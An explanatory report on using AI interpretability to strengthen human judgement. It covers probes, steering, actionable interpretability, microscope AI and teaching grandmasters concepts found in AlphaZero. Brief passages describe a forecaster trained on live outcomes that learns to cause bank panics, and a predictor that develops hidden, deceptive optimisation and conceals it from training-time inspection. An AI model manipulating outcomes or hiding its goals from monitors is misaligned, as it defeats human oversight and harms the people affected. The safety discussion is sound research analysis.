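# Using AI interpretability to strengthen human judgement and control

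## What it means for interpretability to improve human judgement

Interpretability researchers try to explain how an AI model produces its outputs, mainly by examining the numbers the model computes between input and output. They usually do this to make models safer or more reliable. Some also ask whether the same understanding could make people better at reasoning, making decisions, and getting AI systems to do what they intend.

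A doctor reads chest scans with the help of a diagnostic model that is, on average, more accurate than she is. On one scan, the model reports a blood clot in the lung, but she sees none. She could accept the model's answer. She could look for the reasons behind it and use them to decide whether to accept it. She could try to learn what the model detects in such scans that she misses, so that she can catch the next clot herself (the proposal to use models mainly in this way, as objects of study, is called microscope AI). Or she could conclude that the model is wrong and try to correct it.

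Acceptance is the easiest of these to observe in a hospital. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced a tool that detects pulmonary embolism, a clot in an artery of the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the tool flagged; by the second year they rejected 12%. Some rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all. These figures measure how much the radiologists relied on the tool but not how wisely, because rejections would fall whether doctors had learned when to trust the tool or had stopped checking.

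### Reading and changing a model's internals

Reasons and corrections can pass through ordinary conversation, as when a chatbot explains itself in words. Interpretability researchers look further in. A neural network sends its input through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, its activation. In real models the list runs to thousands of entries. Suppose that one layer of the doctor's model produces only three:

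a = (1.2, 1, 1.6)

Researchers often find that some direction in this space of numbers tracks a concept that people recognise. To find one for "fluid around the lungs", they can average the activations for scans that show fluid and subtract the average for scans that do not. Suppose the result, scaled to length one, is

v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

This is a concept vector. The inner product of the activation with it measures how strongly the concept is present:

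a · v = (1.2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0) + (1.6 × 0.8) = 2

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether the activations carry some piece of information. Researchers fit the probe's weights and threshold to activations with known labels. If the weights equalled v and the threshold were 3, the probe would classify this scan, which scores 2, as free of fluid.

Probes only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary of directions. Training pushes it to reproduce the activation accurately while keeping most features at zero. If the dictionary for the doctor's model held ten directions, among them v and u = (0, 1, 0), the autoencoder could rewrite the activation as

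a = 2v + 1u

with the other eight features at zero. A person, or another model, still has to work out what u stands for, for instance by looking at the scans that activate it most. Ten directions can share a space of three numbers because, according to what researchers call the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions so long as few of them are active at once.

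Rewriting activations as features loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The review also cautions against assuming that every concept corresponds to a direction. The success of probes and autoencoders supports the view that some concepts correspond to directions, but researchers have found models in which others do not.

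All of these methods read the model. Activation steering changes it while it runs, by adding a vector to its activations. If a researcher adds three times v, the activation becomes

a + 3v = (1.2 + 1.8, 1, 1.6 + 2.4) = (3, 1, 4)

and its inner product with v rises from 2 to 5. The later layers then carry on from the altered numbers. If they make use of this direction, the model will describe the scan as though it showed more fluid.

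The probe with its threshold of 3 would now report fluid even if the later layers made no use of v, because this follows from the arithmetic alone. The new reading therefore doesn't show that the model's answer would change. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when it tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open language model, on 400 short patient cases. Doctors had judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard, and the model's written answers flagged 65 of these, or 45%. Given one hazardous case and one harmless case, a probe on the model's activations would rank the hazardous one higher about 98% of the time. Yet the best attempt at steering corrected only 19 of the 79 missed hazards and made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Setting 20 hazard-related features of a sparse autoencoder to the levels typical of correctly flagged cases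 changed no verdicts.

The gap between what the probe could detect and what the model wrote is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Basu and colleagues scored the answers by searching for keywords, and a better parser raised the share of flagged hazards from 45% to 73%. They also trained their autoencoder on only these 400 cases. The scoring problem matters less for the disappointing steering result, since the same parser judged the answers before and after steering. *Detection Without Correction*, a 2026 paper on false statements by language models, reports a similar result. Steering along the directions that revealed errors corrected none of them, in models of several designs and sizes. For the doctor, this would mean that a probe could warn her that a case deserves a second look but not give her a way to fix the model. Basu and colleagues themselves suggest using probes to give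 such warnings.

### From Engelbart to Carter and Nielsen

The hope that machines might improve human thinking is much older than these techniques. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) set out a programme for making people better able to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He sorted the means into four classes: artifacts (including computers), language (the concepts and symbols with which a person models the world), methodology, and training. In his example, an architect designs a building on a screen while a computer, his "clerk", draws each revision and works out that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

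Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with their tools, language and methods. On that view, it makes little sense to ask how well the architect would do without the screen. A tool can also work by changing the user's concepts, an idea Carter and Nielsen (2017) took up in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. They contrasted two views of computing. In "cognitive outsourcing", a person hands over a question and receives an answer. In "cognitive transformation", a person learns to think with new representations and operations from the machine, as people already do with maps and algebra.

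Carter and Nielsen's main example was a tool for designing fonts. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learned to generate a letter's 4,096 pixels from 40 numbers. They averaged those numbers over a set of bold fonts and subtracted the average for non-bold fonts to get a "bolding vector". Adding a little of this vector to any font's numbers made the font bolder. The vector v in the doctor's example is constructed the same way, and adding it is steering. The result was better than thickening the lines. When the tool made a capital A bolder, it also moved the crossbar down, which kept the enclosed space open and the letter legible. Professional designers do the same, but nobody had programmed the tool to do it.

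Carter and Nielsen reported that applying too much of the bolding vector roughened the edges of letters and wore away their serifs. They also noted that in some models of faces, a vector for smiling made faces look more feminine, because a larger share of the women than of the men in the training pictures were smiling. A user who learned about smiles from such a model would also learn this accidental association. Carter and Nielsen doubted that such simple vectors would last as a technique. They acknowledged that their real criterion, whether a tool helps people to think and create in new ways, is subjective and hard to measure. The essay reports no test of whether users of the font tool learned anything about fonts.

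### Deciding, learning and directing

"Improving judgement" can mean that people make better decisions while using an interpretability tool, that they remain more skilled after they stop using it, or that they are better able to make the system do what they want. Each of these needs to be tested in a separate experiment.

To test decisions made with the tool, researchers give people cases with known answers, randomly assign the tool to some of them, and compare scores. Scoring the model alone also helps, because doctors who use it may beat their unaided colleagues but still do worse than the model alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. More recent results are more favourable to doctors working with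 AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, and in *RareLens* (2026) doctors diagnosing rare diseases improved substantially with a model's help. The doctors with AI did not outperform the AI alone in either study, so neither showed complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either does separately.

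To isolate what interpretability adds, a trial has to compare doctors who see only the model's advice with doctors who see the same advice and an explanation. A trial that only compares doctors with and without access to the model cannot do this.

To find out whether a tool has improved people's lasting skill, researchers have to test them without it. In *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, the educational psychologist Gavriel Salomon separated effects "with" computers, which improve performance while a person is using them, from effects "of" computers, which remain afterwards and carry over to other tasks. To measure the lasting effects, an experimenter can test people, let them practise with the tool, remove it, and test them again on fresh cases, preferably after a delay. A comparison group should spend the same time practising by ordinary means, because practice alone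 might account for the gain. According to Salomon's *Partners in Cognition* (1991), the benefit of computers depends on the user being consciously engaged in the work. A doctor who merely accepts the tool's answers is not engaged in this way. The lasting effect could even be harmful. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, reviewed more than 500 studies and found early signs that generative AI may erode higher-order skills, though they still treat this as a hypothesis.

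Success in directing a system depends on what this report calls steering capacity: people's ability to get an AI system, or a situation in which AI is used, to go where they intend. Activation steering is one technique that might serve it, and so might a clearer menu. The difficulty in measuring it is that a bad result can have two causes, since the user may have failed to guide the model or the model may have been incapable of the result in the first place. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate them with a simple identity:

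best possible result − result obtained = (best possible result − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − result obtained)

They call the first bracket the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. If a perfect picture would be worth 10 to a user, the best picture the model can make is worth 8, and the user ends up with one worth 5, then the producibility gap is 2 and the steerability gap is 3. To measure steerability alone, Vafa and colleagues asked people to write prompts that would make a model reproduce a picture it had already generated, so they knew the model could produce something like it. Other people judged how closely the results matched the original.

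Users tried to match 554 target pictures by prompting ten image models, and judges found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. Repeated attempts helped little. The fifth was closer to the target than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. More than half of this improvement could have come from luck, since a program that rewrote the first prompt without knowing the target achieved that much. Improvement more than doubled when users could choose among suggested pictures instead of rewriting prompts, but they could have made this gain without understanding the model any better.

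Improving one of these outcomes therefore may not improve the others. Suppose the doctor alone gets 75 cases in 100 right and the model gets 90. If she accepts every answer the model gives, she will get 90 right, but only 75 when the system is down. If she instead studies the model's detections for some months, she might improve to 80 unaided. But if her new confidence leads her to overrule the model when it is right, she may get fewer than 90 right with the model.

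Directing is further complicated because the user supplies the goal. Vafa and colleagues give people a target in their test and don't assess whether it is worth reaching, but in medicine that has to be considered. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports simulations with eight models on published case records, in which a clinician's list of suspected diagnoses could make the AI's later advice better or worse. A model that followed the clinician more faithfully would therefore help only when her suspicions were sound, and would otherwise harm her patient.

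### Actionable interpretability

Much interpretability research measures none of these outcomes, and some researchers in the field want that to change. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability work by what it enables people to do. They call a piece of work actionable if its insights into a model inform or guide actions that serve some goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight. This condition is demanding, because a doctor who reads an explanation, finds it persuasive and then does what she was already going to do does not meet it.

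Interpretability work is more actionable when it specifies an action more precisely (concreteness) and when there is more evidence that the action helps (validation). A paper that locates a direction for lung fluid and says only that this may one day help doctors is low on both. It would be concrete if it proposed that a second radiologist read every scan on which the probe and the model disagree. To validate the proposal, someone would have to apply that rule and count the missed diagnoses, and the results would have to be favourable. Basu and colleagues tested quite specific interventions, but the results gave little reason to adopt most of them.

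Orgad and colleagues admit that much of the field has had little practical effect, and they describe their own examples of success as a relatively small part of the literature. They point to a study by Mosbach and colleagues (2024), which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas and seldom credit them with changing how anyone trains or evaluates a model. They also report that at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers drew a complaint of insufficient actionability from at least one reviewer. This seemingly low figure is harder to interpret, because people who submit to such a workshop have presumably tried to be actionable, and the absence of a complaint doesn't show that anything worked.

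Orgad and colleagues attribute the problem partly to incentives, since journals and conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring a demonstrated use. They also point to technical limits. Researchers often study small models on simplified tasks, and most methods need direct access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the most powerful systems usually don't provide. In one benchmark they cite, ordinary prompting and further training often changed a model's behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods did.

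Some researchers reject the standard. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, has defended interpretability as curiosity-driven science, arguing that nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues largely accept this argument and ask only that the field track practical results alongside exploratory work.

Their definition also covers more than human judgement. An engineer who uses an interpretability finding to fix a fault in a model has done something actionable even if no user reasons any better afterwards. For explanations meant to help people decide, Orgad and colleagues ask for evidence that people perform the task better, work faster, or rely on the model more appropriately. Gathering this evidence typically requires experiments with human participants, and they note that earlier work has not found that explanations reliably improve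 performance.

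## The case for studying a model's knowledge instead of letting it act

Orgad and colleagues want interpretability to change what people do. In a proposal called microscope AI, people would do all of the acting and would only study the model. The idea comes from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who led a team at OpenAI and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post he wrote after long exchanges with Olah. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

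AI developers often aim to build agents, systems that act in the world to pursue a goal. Olah suggested they could instead train a model to predict a body of data, then use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned. He gave the example of Google Translate, whose users type in a sentence and get a translation back. A microscope version would let them study what the network had learned about languages in order to translate. Likewise, the doctor from the earlier example would study what the model detects in scans but never see its output for her patient.

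Olah did not expect microscope AI to become the usual way of using AI. Hubinger's post lists four benefits of interpretability in Olah's order of importance, with microscope AI last, and reports that Olah was mostly counting on the other three. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called microscope AI harder to achieve than agents or advice-giving systems and probably less competitive, but said he found it beautiful. He worried about a future in which people live safely and happily in a world they no longer understand. Someone who shares that worry has a reason to want microscope AI even if agents turn out to be safe.

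### The argument and its premises

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, reduced the proposal to two steps. Developers train a predictive model on data they want to understand, while checking that it does nothing except predict. They then study what it has learned and use this to guide human decisions. For the second step to succeed, four things have to be true:

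1. The model represents something true about the world that people do not know.
2. Researchers can extract it from the model's internals.
3. They can put it in a form that people grasp.
4. People who grasp it make better decisions.

Researchers write M for what a model represents and H for what people know. Machine-only knowledge is then M − H, everything in M that is not also in H. Suppose the doctor's model represents fluid, clots and a faint texture that no radiologist has described, while the doctor knows about fluid, clots and her patient's medical history:

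M = {fluid, clots, texture}

H = {fluid, clots, history}

M − H = {texture}

There is also a set H − M, which here contains the patient's history. If the doctor learns about the texture, she may have an advantage over the model, because she can combine the texture with the history, which the model lacks.

### Why a predictor might be safer than an agent

A model that acts, or that gives advice, may come to choose its outputs for the effects they have. Training can encourage this without anyone intending it. Suppose that a model forecasts bank failures and its developers score each forecast against what later happens. One bank has a 10% chance of failing if its customers stay calm. If the model announces a 99% chance, the customers withdraw their money and the bank fails with a probability of 99%. Both forecasts are accurate in the sense that the announced probability comes true. But their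 expected squared errors differ:

calm forecast: (0.1 × 0.9²) + (0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.09

alarming forecast: (0.99 × 0.01²) + (0.01 × 0.99²) = 0.0099

The alarming forecast scores about nine times better, so training on live outcomes would favour a model that causes panics.

Suppose the developers train the model only on records of banks that failed or survived before the model existed. No forecast can change those records, so training doesn't reward the model for influencing anyone. This is the main safety argument for microscope AI. The protection weakens if the developers later add records of how the public responded to the model's forecasts. Even if they don't, a model can acquire tendencies that training didn't directly reward.

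A second safeguard in microscope AI is that nobody acts on the model's output. A false idea would have to get past the researchers' examination and then the judgement of whoever used it. This helps only if the researchers and users can recognise false ideas.

### Testing the premises

A model that outperforms people does not necessarily contain knowledge they lack. Its advantage may come from calculation, from new combinations of known ideas, or from new concepts. The doctor's model may do better only because it compares every part of every image without getting tired. She already knows how to make those comparisons, though more slowly, so she would have nothing to learn from it. Or the model may have learned that two familiar signs, each harmless alone, usually mean a clot when they appear together. She could learn that combination in an afternoon. The model may instead respond to the nameless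 texture, and then she would have to learn to see something new.

Calculation can still produce facts worth passing on, such as a number that disproves a conjecture, but it can't give people the ability to find the next one. One way to test whether a model's advantage comes from calculation or knowledge would be to restrict how much computation it can use on each case. If it still outperformed people, calculation would be a less likely explanation. Even then, its advantage would not show that any particular thing it represents is true. An accidental association, like the one between smiling and femininity in Carter and Nielsen's face models, can look just like a discovery until someone checks it against other data.

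Extraction is difficult partly because probes need labels, and doctors can't label scans for a texture they have never noticed. Researchers could label the scans by whether the patient later had a clot. A successful probe would show that the model's activations contain information that helps predict clots, but not what the doctor should look for. A sparse autoencoder might isolate the texture as a feature, or its reconstruction might leave the texture out.

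The size of models makes it harder to extract their knowledge. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said the largest circuit (a group of connected parts within a network) his field had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions. He was still optimistic because the same patterns recur within and across networks, so researchers don't have to work out each one from scratch. Hubinger thought developers could train powerful predictors at a competitive cost, but left open how expensive it would be to extract what the predictors had learned.

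Some of what researchers have learned from studying networks is more about the network than the world. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* says Olah's team found image networks that detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the results. This would interest anyone building a dog detector, but it would teach a vet nothing new about dogs. Olah has argued that understanding a model also requires understanding its data, much as an astronomer who looks through a telescope learns about the stars. That seems right for some findings, but a radiologist would need evidence that a particular finding was about the world and not just the network.

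Olah himself gave a reason to doubt that people could understand what researchers extract. He thought very simple models are easy to interpret, somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent concepts properly, and stronger ones become clearer again. He gave the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier that was easier to interpret than the older, less powerful AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until models reached roughly human-level performance. He guessed that beyond that point their concepts would remain crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

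If he is right, interpretability will work best on M ∩ H, the concepts that models share with people, and will start to fail where M − H, the set of concepts that only models have, becomes large. Hubinger's post suggests that this decline may only reflect the limits of an unaided person, and that an overseer with AI assistance might continue to understand. But that overseer would rely on the outputs of another AI, and microscope AI was meant to avoid such reliance. There may be simpler remedies, such as coining words for machine concepts or teaching people those concepts through examples.

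The final premise is that people who understand the new knowledge make better decisions. The doctor who learns about the texture may catch more clots, or she may become overconfident and see it where it isn't. Neither Olah nor Hubinger offered experiments on this, and their essays present microscope AI as a direction for research. The most direct evidence on learning from a model's internals comes from chess grandmasters who studied concepts found inside the program AlphaZero.

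### Speed, size and the danger of training

Even if every premise holds, a person who studies a model and then acts will usually be slower than a model that acts directly. A hospital that needs to screen thousands of scans overnight can't wait for its doctors to read them all, however much they have learned from studying a model. Hubinger accepted that microscope AI would not help with tasks that need fine motor control, or with small decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them would cost too much.

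He thought it had a better chance where an organisation makes only a few important decisions, such as those of a chief executive or research director, because the cost of involving a person is small compared with the stakes. Some customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker, for instance because they find one easier to negotiate with. People could also use what they learn from a microscope to build other systems safely, and let those handle the routine work.

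This reply depends on competitors leaving enough time. Olah agreed that agents would probably be more competitive by default. He hoped that AI researchers would come to value understanding more, or that a leading group of developers would be far enough ahead to keep using microscopes for a while. A group in a close race would have much less reason to delay building agents.

Another objection is that some knowledge may be impossible to summarize accurately. A model may identify clots by adding up thousands of weak clues, and any summary short enough for a doctor to remember would then lose most of the accuracy. Olah compared a full understanding of a network to computer code reconstructed from a finished program. He thought that people could understand such code, but that it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The kernel has millions of lines,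 too many for a doctor to keep in mind while reading a scan.

She doesn't need all of the model's knowledge, though. If ten clues she can learn account for a fifth of the model's advantage, she gains that fifth. How much a model's knowledge can be compressed probably varies by field, and researchers can only find out by trying. Partial understanding is less useful for safety, because the summary could leave out the dangerous part of the model.

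A model strong enough to be worth studying may be unsafe to train. Hubinger worried that a predictor could contain hidden optimisation, meaning that it searches for actions that serve some goal. It isn't clear that a model can always predict without optimising. To predict a strong chess player's next move, for example, a model may have to work out which move is best. Hubinger made the general point that any model that can answer which action an agent should take in a given situation probably has to run some kind of search.

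Hubinger also cited an argument by Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimisation, but noted that it concerns an ideal no computer could reach, so real predictors might be completely fine. To guard against this risk, Hubinger proposed inspecting the model throughout training and stopping at any sign of optimisation. This would fail if the model began to optimise and learned to hide it before the tools could detect it.

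Microscope AI needs excellent interpretability tools both to check that the model is safe and to learn from it. But tools that good would make agents safer too, because developers could inspect an agent for dangerous goals before releasing it. This weakens the safety case for preferring microscopes, though it doesn't affect Olah's wish that people should understand the world they live in. It may also help explain why he put auditing first among the benefits of interpretability and microscopes last.

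### When a model writes down what it has found

When Olah and Hubinger were writing, language models could not reliably report new discoveries, but by 2026 some could. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that, according to the company, solved long-standing open problems or made substantial progress on them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduced 722 manuscripts of results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that these fell into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most of the results took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a product anyone can buy.

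If a model can write a paper about its discovery, there seems to be little reason to search for the discovery in its activations. Extracting it then takes a few hours of computing, and the result is written in ordinary mathematical language. This is a serious challenge to microscope AI, although the manuscripts are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

The claims are OpenAI's, and nobody has independently verified the whole collection. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted 14 more manuscripts that had needed repairs, which they considered normal for frontier mathematics (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). They reported that OpenAI claimed to have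 fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies each step of an argument. (An early press count was lower, at 127 of the 372.) A Lean check shows that the formal proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet done this for the October results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a related mismatch in the same model's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the Lean code probably did solve the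 problem, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs.

The number of withdrawals was still three by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the majority that had no Lean check.

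Microscope AI was supposed to give people understanding as well as correct results. Infobae reports that a colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought those he had read cited other mathematicians better than earlier texts had. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) describes an open letter that 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote after the Navier–Stokes announcement. They warned that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter.

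A correct proof moves a fact from M − H into H, but it may not move the ideas that led the model to the proof. Leech and colleagues classed 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples. A reader can check a counterexample and learn that a conjecture is false without knowing how anyone would think to look for it. General proofs tend to reveal more, because each step has to justify the next, but they still leave out failed attempts and the hunches that made one approach look more promising than another.

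Some of this is missing only because OpenAI has not published it. The company released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for just ten of the results, and has not said which of the 4,000 problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland has asked it to publish the failures. OpenAI could publish this material without any interpretability research, and if mathematicians then understood the results, that would be evidence against the need for microscopes.

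That would leave whatever the model computes without putting it into words. When it chooses between two approaches, its activations may represent a similarity to a distant area of mathematics that its written reasoning never mentions. In a simpler case, Basu and colleagues' probe detected patient hazards that the model's answers often omitted. Doctors had already identified these hazards, so they were not machine-only knowledge. Other models write no reasoning. The doctor's model gives only a diagnosis, and a model that predicts a protein's structure gives only coordinates. Without interpretability, people can learn from such models only by comparing inputs with outputs.

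Studying a model's internals may also matter more in fields where claims are hard to check. Mathematicians can verify a proof without trusting its author, sometimes with software such as Lean, so it makes little difference whether an agent or a pure predictor wrote it. Doctors have no equivalent way to check a new sign of disease. If a model told a doctor to watch for a faint texture in scans, she might need years of patient records to find out whether the advice was sound. Evidence that the model relies on the texture when it reads scans would not prove the advice correct, but it could rule out the possibility that the model had made up the explanation.

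Nobody outside OpenAI can look for such evidence in the mathematics model, because the company has not released it. Researchers with access could give two groups of mathematicians the same manuscripts and also show one group which features were active when the model chose its approach. Both groups would then try related problems without the model. If the group shown the features did better, its members would have learned something from the model's internals that the manuscripts had not taught them.

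## Teaching grandmasters concepts found inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. PNAS published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025. This isn't microscope AI in Hubinger's strict sense, because DeepMind trained AlphaZero to win games and not only to predict. But it tests the same premises, from whether the model contains knowledge that people lack to whether people play better after learning it.

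Chess suits such a test because centuries of recorded games and ideas give researchers a reasonable picture of what people know. Checking whether a new idea works is also easier in chess than in medicine.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) had earlier found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the program's network. Schut and colleagues looked for the concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack (M − H). They included new ideas and new ways of combining familiar ones, but excluded any advantage that came from calculation alone.

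### Finding a concept by comparing lines of play

For each position, AlphaZero's neural network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who is likely to win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. The search produces one preferred line of play and many rejected ones.

Schut and colleagues assumed that a preferred line usually has a reason behind it, such as gaining space or protecting a piece, and that the reason corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To look for that direction, they took a preferred and a rejected line from the same position and recorded the activation at one layer after each move. Call these activations z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ, where t counts the moves. They then searched for the vector v that solves

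minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

T is the length of the line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one after every move. Keeping the sum small pushes most entries of v to zero, which removes those not needed to distinguish the two lines.

Suppose that the layer computes only three numbers and that each line is two moves long:

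after move 1: z⁺ = (2, 1, 1) and z⁻ = (1, 1, 1), a difference of (1, 0, 0)

after move 2: z⁺ = (4, 0, 1) and z⁻ = (2, 1, 0), a difference of (2, −1, 1)

The vector (1, −1, 1) satisfies the condition, because its inner products with the two differences are 1 and 4. The vector (1, 0, 0) does too, with inner products of 1 and 2, and the method ranks it higher because the absolute values of its entries sum to 1 instead of 3. As stated, the condition also allows a vector of zeros, which has the smallest sum, so a working version must require some margin between the lines. With a margin of 1, the best answer here is (1, 0, 0).

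Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these plans, the researchers reversed the inequality, so that the concept had to be weaker in the preferred line. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them might have been arbitrary.

In a real layer with 16,384 numbers, many vectors could separate two short lines. To narrow the choice, the researchers also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branched off from it one or more moves later. They looked for advanced ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on Elo, the standard chess rating scale, which means the stronger one should score about 61% of the available points against the weaker one.

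To decide which layers to search, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and measured the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions it spans. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. At layer 23, which feeds into the choice of move, it was 6,771 and 6,544. The boards themselves had nearly equal ranks (728 and 730), so the higher ranks for AlphaZero's games don't seem to be merely the result of more varied positions.

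AlphaZero's positions therefore span at least 412 directions at layer 19 that the grandmasters' positions do not. Schut and colleagues take the higher rank as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack, and they searched for concepts in these two layers. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a direction need not be a concept, and some of the extra directions may reflect situations that grandmasters understand but avoid in their own games.

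A vector that separates two lines may also play no part in AlphaZero's choice between them. Basu and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to steer their medical model. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues checked for this with an amplification test, using activation steering to strengthen a concept and measuring how the network's choice of moves changed. Such a test can show whether AlphaZero uses a concept, but not whether anyone else could learn it.

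### Choosing concepts worth teaching

Many of the vectors the search produces are useless for teaching because they stand for ideas players already know or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept a concept only if a weaker network could learn it from examples and it seemed to be missing from human play.

The examples, which the researchers call prototypes, were positions in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. In one, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This is slow and relieves the pressure on Black's king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across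 the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

The student was a copy of AlphaZero saved earlier in its training. The researchers chose the latest copy that agreed with the finished program's top move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, so the student could play chess but mostly didn't know the concept. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. If it then agreed with the finished program more often on prototypes it had not been trained on, it had learned something general.

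Any student might improve by copying a stronger player, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these improved significantly less. In the cases the paper plots, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would otherwise have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

Even when tested on random positions, the students trained on prototypes did better than those trained on random positions. Prototypes may therefore be better training material in general, whatever concept they illustrate. Because the student was an earlier version of the same program, the test also provides little evidence about which concepts a person could learn.

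The researchers tested whether a concept was novel by comparing how accurately they could rebuild its vector from directions common in AlphaZero's games and from directions common in human games. Suppose the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), the main direction in human games is (1, 0), and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). The best reconstruction from human games is (0.6, 0), which leaves an error of 0.8. The best reconstruction from AlphaZero's games is (0, 0.8), which leaves an error of 0.6. The novelty score is the difference, 0.2, and because it is positive, the concept fits AlphaZero's games better. The researchers repeated the comparison with different numbers of directions and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error every time.

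A concept can pass this test even if people already know it. It may just be less evident in human games than in AlphaZero's. Grandmasters might also understand an idea but rarely play it, perhaps because it is too risky with limited time on the clock.

The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of those that remained. Out of 1,000 candidates, the first filter would leave 24 and the second would leave 17 or 18. The selection therefore depends mostly on what an earlier version of AlphaZero can learn, and much less on what people already know.

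### Four grandmasters and their scores

All four players held or had held a world championship title. In the first phase, each player tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the second phase, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. Each player received a different set of concepts.

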